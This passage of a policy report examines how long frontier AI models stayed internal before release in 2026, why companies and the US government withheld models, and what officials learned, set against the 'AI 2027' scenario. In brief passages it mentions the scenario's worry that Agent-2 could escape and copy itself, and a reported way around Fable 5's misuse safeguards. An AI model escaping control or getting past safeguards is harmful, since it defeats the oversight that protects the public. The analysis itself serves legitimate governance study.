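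| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 7 April 2026, with restricted release | None; Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is the nearest equivalent | Anthropic; Axios |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrawn on 12 June, controls lifted on 30 June; Mythos 5 restricted | Axios; America First Policy Institute |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | By late June 2026 | Unknown | AI Futures Notes |
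| Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | August 2026 | None planned | Mowshowitz; Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | By 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Axios |
| Fable 5.2 | Unknown | By 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 |

Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with a firm date for the start of internal use, so only its release gap can be compared directly with the scenario's. Its gap of three and a half months is about three times the 1.2 months Lifland and Jurkovic estimated for spring 2025, and a little over half of Agent-2's. No gap in the table reaches six months when measured from a documented start of internal use. The gaps for GPT-4 and o1 reach six months only when measured from the end of pretraining or from a first result.

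Some of the missing dates matter more than others. For Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use during the pre-release period", which shows that there was a gap but not how long it lasted. GPT-5.6's gap had probably ended by 3 September, since GPT-6 Astra is presumably the better model.

### Long until 2024, short in 2025

The long gaps before 2025 in the table are all OpenAI's, though Anthropic also finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022 and didn't release it until March 2023. OpenAI was well ahead after ChatGPT, and Shlegeris thinks it could risk holding back a leading model for seven months then but can't now. So OpenAI's early gaps may reflect its large lead more than the habits of the industry. OpenAI's gap for GPT-4o was shorter. Outside testers had versions of the model about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, and it was still in training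 for some of that time.

There are few internal dates for 2025, but miclchen's list gives a minimum for how long several models stayed unreleased. If outside testers had a version by a certain day, the company did too.

| Model | Outside testers had a version by | General release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
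| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

A developer may have a model for a very long time before inviting testers, so these numbers can't show that gaps had become short. METR, for example, got o1-preview only nine days before release, ten months after Q* existed.

The case for short gaps in 2025 has to rest on other evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic put the upper end of their estimate at six months. Shlegeris's impression, from talking constantly with company staff, is that the waits before release have shrunk.

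At the end of the year, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told colleagues about a new model codenamed Garlic, which did well against Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on OpenAI's own tests of coding and reasoning. Altman told staff that another reasoning model, which OpenAI was about to launch, was "ahead" of Gemini 3. OpenAI seemed to be losing ground to Google at the time, so both men had good reason to be generous about their own models. Even so, their claims put OpenAI's unreleased models only level with, or somewhat ahead of, products that anyone could already buy from Google and Anthropic, and a rival's release closes the gap between internal and public models as much as OpenAI's own would.

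The main exception in 2025 is OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model, which reached gold-medal level on the contest's problems. Delaney and Acharya noted in August that this model was still months from release when OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, and they took this as a sign of a growing hidden frontier. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the same month that the Olympiad model was also the company's best at competitive programming and in many other areas. GPT-5 was therefore not OpenAI's best model, even for some kinds of work that customers pay for.

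So it is fair to call the gap "short in 2025" for the main commercial models, but not for everything OpenAI had in-house. This judgment is based more on informed opinion than on dates.

### Split in 2026

In 2026 it stops making sense to talk about a single typical gap. Some models still went to everyone in what looks like the ordinary time. Claude Fable 5.1 is a useful case because its gap has a maximum. Its training data run to June 2026, according to Anthropic, and the company released it after the August risk report and before Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A model can't have learned about June before June, so the finished Fable 5.1 was at most about five months old when customers got it, and it may have been much younger. (Anthropic's staff could have used an earlier version trained on older data, which this method would miss.)

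Other models went only to selected users, or to nobody. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few partners because of its hacking ability, and the government kept GPT-5.6 from the public for a time. Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less capable than the Mythos Preview its staff already had. OpenBrain does something similar in the scenario when it sells Agent-3-mini while using Agent-3 internally, but Anthropic had publicly disclosed that the better model existed.

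Access can also differ within a single model. Since June, Anthropic has sold the same weights under two names, with tighter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users. The question of whether a company has released its best model no longer has a yes or no answer, because a customer may be able to use the model to write contracts but not to design a chip.

Model 2 is the closest model to Agent-2 in the public record. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. By that measure, it was the best of the three at AI research, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and Anthropic had no plan to release it. Mythos 5's score is also a small reason to doubt that Fable 5 fully matched Mythos Preview at research, even before accounting for Fable 5's safeguards.

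Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them. Model 2 would fit the scenario rather well if staff used it to do research, but if they only tested it, it was never deployed internally and so had no release gap. Anthropic did not tell Axios which was the case.

The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. Model 2 would fit the dates, since the risk report covers events up to 15 July, but neither source states that Model 2 is that successor.

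### Mathematical results from models nobody else could use

OpenAI published a series of mathematical results between October and December 2026, several of them from internal models. On 6 October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate answers to hard questions (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). On 24 November it released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes (Gil Kalai, November 2026). The clearest case of an internal model came on 4 December, when OpenAI released six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar credited the result to an unreleased model in a report that month.

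In this case, the results were public although the model was unreleased. Outsiders usually have to trust the company's account of what an unreleased model can do, or wait for a tester's. But a mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof without access to the model that wrote it. A verified proof therefore shows that the company had at least that much ability by the date the proof was published.

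On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). That eight-day delay is very short compared with the months in *AI 2027*, but it doesn't show how long the models had the ability to find such a proof. They may have been capable of it for some time before anyone tried them on that conjecture.

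These results are weaker evidence of how far the public models had fallen behind. A published proof is a model's best output, perhaps after many attempts and with a great deal of computing power. Customers rarely spend that much on one question, so nobody can tell from the proof alone whether the best public model would have found it with the same budget. The gap in mathematics in late 2026 could have come from much more capable internal models, or mostly from higher spending on each problem.

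It is also easy for a company to be open about mathematics. A famous proof brings OpenAI admiration and gives its rivals little they can use. Publishing a better way to train models, which is the kind of result OpenBrain's models produce, would help rivals a lot and earn little admiration. Quick publication in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a company would reveal progress in AI research as quickly.

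### The two-month estimate

The most direct estimate of the gap in this period comes from the America First Policy Institute, which estimates that leading companies' best internal models in early 2026 were about two months more advanced than the best public ones. The institute cites no source for the number and describes no method. The figure lies between Lifland and Jurkovic's 1.2 months and Shlegeris's 2.5 and might be based on either, but that is a guess, and neither of those numbers measures how much better the internal models were.

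The Institute expects a gap of some weeks because, after training, engineers have to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on the tasks customers care about. That is a reasonable explanation of the ordinary delay, and two months is a plausible length for it. But two months looks too low for Anthropic from late February, since staff there had Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public had Fable 5.

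The Institute also thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give selected defenders access before the public. This reasoning conflates the release gap with the knowledge gap. Early access can lengthen the release gap if the public has to wait for the program to finish, but it shortens the knowledge gap, because dozens of outside organizations find out what the model can do and the company has to announce something. Under the older practice, those organizations would have known nothing until the public release.

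### What a month is worth

A delay in months says little about capability unless one knows how fast models are improving. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough conversion. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rise in the best public score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. For a gap of 2.5 months, that gives:

14 points per year × (2.5 ÷ 12) years ≈ 2.9 points

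So insiders would be about 3 points ahead, which is a bit more than a third of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (around 8 points, according to Epoch AI). The two-month estimate converts to 2.3 points, and the three and a half months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 convert to about 4.

The calculation assumes that internal models improve at the same pace as public ones, only earlier. That was probably about right for 2025, but there are reasons to doubt it for 2026. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, though it attributed them to something other than AI speeding up the research. It later reported a similar departure from the trend for Mythos 5. If METR's estimate for October is right and capabilities at Anthropic were by then advancing about twice as fast as before, a 2.5-month gap there would amount to nearly 6 points.

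The public trend will also be late to show such a change. If research inside a company doubles in speed today and the company releases everything 2.5 months late, public scores will keep rising at the old pace for 2.5 months. A growing delay makes public progress slower than internal progress. If the delay rises from two months to four over a year, the public sees only ten months' worth of internal progress in that year, so the public trend underestimates the internal one by a sixth.

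Other public data suggest a rate higher than 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by 8 points, or four months, which works out at 24 points a year. The two rates needn't agree exactly, because scores jump when a new model comes out and the 14-point trend includes the slower months of 2024 and 2025. But the choice of rate affects how much time Anthropic's internal lead represents. Brinton found that the company's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones from February to September, which is 2.5 months of progress at 24 points a year or 4.3 months at 14. The actual delay for Mythos Preview falls between the two, so there isn't much reason to prefer either rate.

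A reasonable range for a 2.5-month gap in 2026 is 3 to 6 points. Even 6 points is smaller than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and far smaller than the difference between Agent-4 and what OpenBrain's customers have in September 2027.

### What the record leaves out

This record covers only models that outsiders have heard of. If a company trained an excellent model and secretly used it for a year, as *AI 2027* predicts, the model would not appear in the table. The lack of long secret gaps in the record is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

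Anthropic's remark about "many" exploratory models suggests that much work goes unseen. So does the number of internal research projects Chen has to rank at OpenAI, which is about 300 according to the description of a December 2025 Core Memory Podcast interview with him. Most of these presumably never produce a model that is better than the public ones at anything important. An unreleased model matters here only if it is better than the models people can already buy, and the total number of unreleased models is a poor guide to how many are.

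There is also a bias in the other direction, because a list of famous cases will make the typical gap look longer than it is. People remember GPT-4, o1 and Mythos because the waits were long or the models were startling, while a model that took five weeks to reach customers attracts little attention.

Leaving out models that are still unreleased also lowers the average. Model 2 and OpenAI's December mathematics model have no release date, so their gaps can't be included, although they could turn out to be the longest of all. An average of the completed gaps at the end of March 2026 would have left out Mythos Preview for the same reason.

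The net effect of these biases can't be calculated, but they affect the years differently. The record for 2022 to 2024 is fairly complete, because former employees have talked and the important models of that period have long since been released or overtaken. There would be little reason left to hide a secret model from 2023, even one that was better than anything public at the time. The record is thinnest for late 2026. Anthropic's August report stopped at 15 July, so a model finished on 16 July could have been in use for a month when the report came out and still not appear in it.

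## Why companies and the US government held models back in 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain claims that Agent-2 is too dangerous to release, but it withholds the model mainly to focus on internal research. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all held back frontier models, and all cited danger. Their conduct gives some indication of whether danger was the real reason. A company worried about misuse should warn the people at risk and release the model once its safeguards work, while one that mainly wants a private research tool has no reason to do either.

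Whether the company keeps using the model internally is a less reliable sign, because its meaning depends on the type of danger. OpenBrain's safety team worries that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself. That could also happen during internal research, so OpenBrain would restrict its own use if it took the warning seriously. But if the danger is that customers will hack into hospitals, a company can keep the model from customers and still use it for research without contradicting itself.

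### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In the weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers have fixed the flaws in all three examples, so Anthropic's account isn't the only evidence of the danger.

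According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company decided against general release largely because of these skills. A footnote adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the decision. Under that policy, Anthropic assesses risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it judged all of them low enough for release. Anthropic therefore gave up sales that its rules would have allowed. But this also meant outsiders had no written rule for checking the decision or telling when it should end.

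Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

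Keeping Mythos Preview away from competitors was probably not the main reason for holding it back. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first to get it, and all three develop their own AI models, though the terms limited them to using it for cybersecurity work.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic held its model back to give defenders a head start, which would be worth little once attackers could get a similar model elsewhere.

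In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed. A week later it released Fable 5. It could probably do this because it decided to accept more false alarms, not because it had solved the problem. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but not very precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the filters would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

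Competition may have encouraged that decision. OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to the government in early June, and on one hacking benchmark the model roughly matched Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Penn instead told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the guardrails. Both explanations could be true, but the evidence for competitive pressure is circumstantial.

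OpenAI's similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted defenders access to its models before a wide public release, according to the America First Policy Institute, which describes such programs as a new industry norm. Those with unrestricted access include security researchers, government partners and companies. In October, Anthropic turned its own arrangement into three tiers of access for security professionals, with the Glasswing members in the tier called Specialized Access. Restricted release is therefore no longer only a step before public release.

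AI 2027 has nothing quite like the limited release of Mythos Preview. In the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't offer Agent-2 to any outside company, and the 250 people who officially know about the model are all OpenBrain employees or federal officials. By June, about 200 organizations had been invited to use Mythos Preview, so a large part of the software industry knew about the model before the public had anything as good.

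### The government recalls one model and delays another

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

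A US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to public reporting summarized in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. He relied on the department's powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

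Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers this use of both powers unprecedented. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Since 2009, it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

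Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few simple, known flaws, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's side is hard to assess because, according to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the concern.

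In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for its own foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned the next day.

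The government's order took away the public's best model for two and a half weeks, but it named only two models and did not cover their successors. The America First Policy Institute points out that Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore have kept using an even better unreleased model, if the company had one.

The same month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June, and CEO Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release,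 but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it had not expected such severe limits.

OpenAI complied with the request but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), arguing that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. After the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

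It is debatable how voluntary this was. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the government had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing. Trump's executive order of 2 June also rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI received the request while a government order was keeping its main rival's best model offline, so refusing would have been risky. OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use a model. The government may therefore not be responsible for all 13 days.

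The US government restricted OpenAI two weeks after it acted against Anthropic, which makes a political grudge less likely as the main reason for the action against Anthropic. A grudge is still possible, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and because Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request.

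In both June episodes, the company wanted to sell its model and the government held it back, which is nearly the reverse of what happens with Agent-2 in the scenario. The episodes support the expectation that competition would push companies to release models quickly, but they also show that competition isn't enough to keep the release gap short if the government resists.

### Anthropic's pause in November

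On 30 November, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. CEO Dario Amodei announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that AI is surpassing humans in one domain after another, and that companies need to slow down enough to handle this safely. He still thinks that stopping AI development altogether would be neither possible nor desirable.

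The November pause is the closest any company has come to OpenBrain's policy on Agent-2. It covers every new frontier model and has no end date, whereas in April Anthropic withheld one model. Anthropic's own researchers need to wait only 14 days before they use a new model to work on capabilities. If the filters take six months, they will have had the model for about five and a half months of research before customers get it.

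Anthropic differs from OpenBrain in two ways that make its stated reason more believable. It announced the pause publicly, and it also delayed training its next model, which a company that only wanted to do research in private would not do. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but the training delay is better evidence because he is describing his own company.

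The length of the pause should provide more evidence of the motive. In June, Anthropic dealt with imprecise filters by letting them block too much. If it could do the same for its next model and chooses not to, the filters are probably not the only reason for the pause. But the next model may be dangerous enough that even very broad filters would let too much through. Outsiders would have difficulty telling these two situations apart for the first few months.

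### Other reasons to hold a model back

Large models are expensive to run, and a company may not have enough chips to serve everyone. Anthropic's prices and subscription terms provide some evidence of this. It priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, 60% less but still twice the price of the Opus models. According to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use*, some subscriptions included Fable only until 22 June, after which customers might have to pay extra unless Anthropic had enough capacity to extend the offer.

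But a chip shortage is a reason to charge a high price or keep a waiting list. Anthropic had already set a high price in April, and still chose customers based on how much other people depend on their software. Cost therefore explains Fable's terms better than it explains why the public couldn't buy Mythos Preview.

Unfinished training explains the early part of the wait well. Anthropic's staff received only an early version on 24 February, and the company tested a later one before the announcement on 7 April. After that, the model was good enough for partners to use on critical software, so the remaining work was on the safeguards. Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it may have spent some of April and May finishing Mythos 5, a slightly better model that it could offer for less. Unfinished training explains very little of the wait for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI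 had priced and was ready to sell.

Some observers suspect that the talk of danger is advertising, but that would better explain why Anthropic announced Mythos Preview so loudly than why it held the model back. A company can advertise a model while selling it, and withholding it for months is an expensive way to get attention. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions the view that Anthropic wants to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. Calling a model too dangerous to sell does make it sound impressive, and the timing offers a little support for this view, since Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in early June.

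The best-documented commercial motive is keeping help with AI research away from rivals. Fable 5 came out with a hidden safeguard that made answers worse when users asked for help building a frontier model, for example by altering the prompt. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, and gave as its reason the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development". AI researchers were furious, and within two days Anthropic promised to tell users whenever it blocked such a request or passed it to a weaker model.

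Anthropic has given several reasons for this block. In the system card, it worries about speeding up other developers whose safeguards may not be as good. Its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. A spokesperson also told Fortune that the block keeps foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimize their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). These reasons may all be sincere, but the block also protects Anthropic's lead.

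Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, suggested a way to tell the difference. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research too much, he argued, the company with the best model should stop using it for that research and let everyone else have it, so that the frontier would not advance. Anthropic did not do this in June. The 14-day wait it adopted in November is a small step in that direction, but Howard proposed a permanent stop.

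Anthropic protected its research lead by putting a filter on a model it was selling, whereas Stix and colleagues had expected a company with that aim to keep the model to itself. AI Futures Notes suggests that a filter lets a company sell its model to lawyers and employers of biologists while making it less useful to rival labs. If such filters work well, a company that wants to protect its research may not need a long release gap. Public models would then lag mainly in AI research, which most people would hardly miss.

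The cases from the first half of 2026 are also a fairly weak test of the research motive, because the models weren't yet good enough at research. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. In AI 2027, Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace. METR's October finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that the research motive was stronger by the November pause than in April.

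### Fable 5 and Agent-3-mini

Fable 5 looks like a real-world counterpart to Agent-3-mini in the AI 2027 scenario. Each is a public version of a stronger model that the company had held back, and each company relied on safeguards against misuse. Both launches were also good for business.

The main difference is in how the companies weakened their public models. Agent-3-mini is a smaller model that is cheap to run but worse than Agent-3 in general, so OpenBrain's customers are somewhat behind in everything. Fable 5 is the full Mythos 5 with filters in front of it, and it was Anthropic's most expensive general release when it came out. Its customers were level with Anthropic's partners in most things, including contracts and ordinary code. They were well behind in a few areas such as hacking, where they got an answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer.

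The launches also differ in how much the companies knew about the danger. OpenBrain launches Agent-3-mini after a week of outside testing, despite alarming early results. Anthropic says it, two governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours over several weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, and that nobody found a general way past them.

Someone who fully gets past Fable's filters has Mythos 5, while someone who gets past the safeguards on Agent-3-mini still has only the smaller model. This helps explain why the government reacted so strongly to a report of a bypass, even if Anthropic was right that this one was trivial.

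## What governments were told, and what the law lets them demand

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells the White House about Agent-2 within a month, Congress is not informed, and America's allies see only the models it deploys externally. Events in 2026 mostly support the first claim. The other two need more qualification, partly because California, New York and the European Union now have laws that apply to the internal use of AI models.

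### The US executive

Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the Commerce Department since 2024. By May 2026 they had renegotiated them, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed their own, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before deployment, which normally means before release to customers, so there is no obvious time to test a model that a company doesn't plan to release.

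President Trump added a second channel on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which was to work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model, possibly one still under development, is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
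2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which can come long before the public release. This could give officials early access to a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using it widely on 24 February 2026, and the company announced its partners' access on 7 April. Thirty days before the announcement is 8 March, so officials could have had the model 12 days after the staff did. The first partners got it some weeks before the announcement, and counting back from then would have allowed officials to have it even sooner. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company that offered two days would also be within the framework.

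If a developer never plans to share a model, there is no release date to count back from. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It points out that the government has no view at all into a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. It also worries about theft. If a foreign government stole a model that American officials had never seen, it would have better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure. (In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in the same month the White House hears of it, so early disclosure would give defenders some warning but might not prevent the theft.)

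The order does mention models "under development", but the institute finds it unclear whether this gives the government access to them, or at what stage. It proposes three remedies:

- The agencies could interpret those words to mean that they get access as soon as a model equals or beats the best one its developer already has.
- The President could require top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies.
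- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models, including test scores, security weaknesses and how much computing power they devote to using them. The President could make this compulsory or voluntary.

The first remedy would be the quickest, but a company could still decline to take part. The second would close the loophole if the President has the power to impose it. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the President couldn't have imposed licensing anyway without a new law from Congress or an existing statute to rely on, and the order doesn't rely on one. A duty to hand over models would probably face the same objection, though it isn't quite a licensing scheme. Regular reports would be the least demanding for companies, and officials would still have learned about Agent-2 within weeks.

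All three remedies rely on the order's test of hacking ability, a weakness that matters for the scenario. Agent-2 would pass that test easily, but a model that was much better than its predecessor at AI research and no better at hacking might not count as new. The institute suggests adding tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models become good enough in those areas, but it doesn't propose one for AI research.

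The agencies may already have closed the loophole. They finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and in mid-October outsiders still could not tell which models it covered.

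On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to internal and external audits and to scrutiny by their boards, and that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. An external auditor could in principle examine a model that only employees use, but the auditor's findings don't automatically reach the government.

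### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The best evidence that officials hear about unreleased models comes from outside these formal arrangements. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies say they promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

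The public found out in a more confusing way. On 2 December the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies, without explaining what the companies had found. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply that week. On 5 December, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm the public.

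So part of the executive branch knew about a serious capability of unreleased models before the public did, and helped decide when the public would find out. This is close to what happens in *AI 2027*, and it is a counterexample to the America First Policy Institute's claim that undisclosed models are "entirely unknown" to the government.

The disclosure is weaker evidence that the government would learn about a model like Agent-2. The companies reported the weaknesses but may not have given officials access to the models that found them. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported them. And this discovery was unusually easy to tell the government about, because replacing the internet's cryptography takes years and needs official help, and a company that hid such a discovery would be in serious trouble if it came out. A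 company that had found a way to double the speed of its own research wouldn't need the NSA's help.

*AI 2027* is therefore probably right that the executive branch would hear early, at least about dangers to national security. Its account of the motive is also sound. OpenBrain briefs the White House because it fears what the government could do to it, and companies had more reason for that fear in 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework has been voluntary in name only since the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

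But that pressure works mainly on companies that want to sell something, because a company that needs the government's goodwill to launch a product will show the government that product. A company with no launch planned has less to lose by keeping quiet, at least until someone leaks the information.

### Congress

Congress had less information than the executive, even about the executive's own framework for vetting AI models. According to the Center for American Progress, several senators wrote to the administration to ask for critical information about the framework. The Center also wants Congress to hold hearings.

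Members of Congress were better informed about the models than their counterparts in *AI 2027*, who have no public source on Agent-2. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly in April and disclosed Model 2 in August, so anyone in Congress could read about both.

Congress had also done little with what it knew. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, suggests how hard it is to write a law that covers internal models. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT analyze it in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which covers the law as of January 2026.

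The bill would require every developer of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model. But the bill defines deployment as releasing a model outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never planned to release its model. The department would also have to know which companies to ask. Under this bill, OpenBrain could have used Agent-2 for months without breaking the law, unless the department had requested these materials and OpenBrain had refused.

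### State and European law

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the governors signed in September and December 2025, both apply to internal use. The EU's AI Act probably does too. The table follows the interpretation in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

| Law | When it covers internal use | What officials receive about internal models | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
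|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | When a large developer uses a model "extensively" | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, if the model has some link to New York | The same, and developers must register every two years | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably when a company puts a model to its own use in the EU | A general description of the company's safety process | Reports required even for unreleased models |

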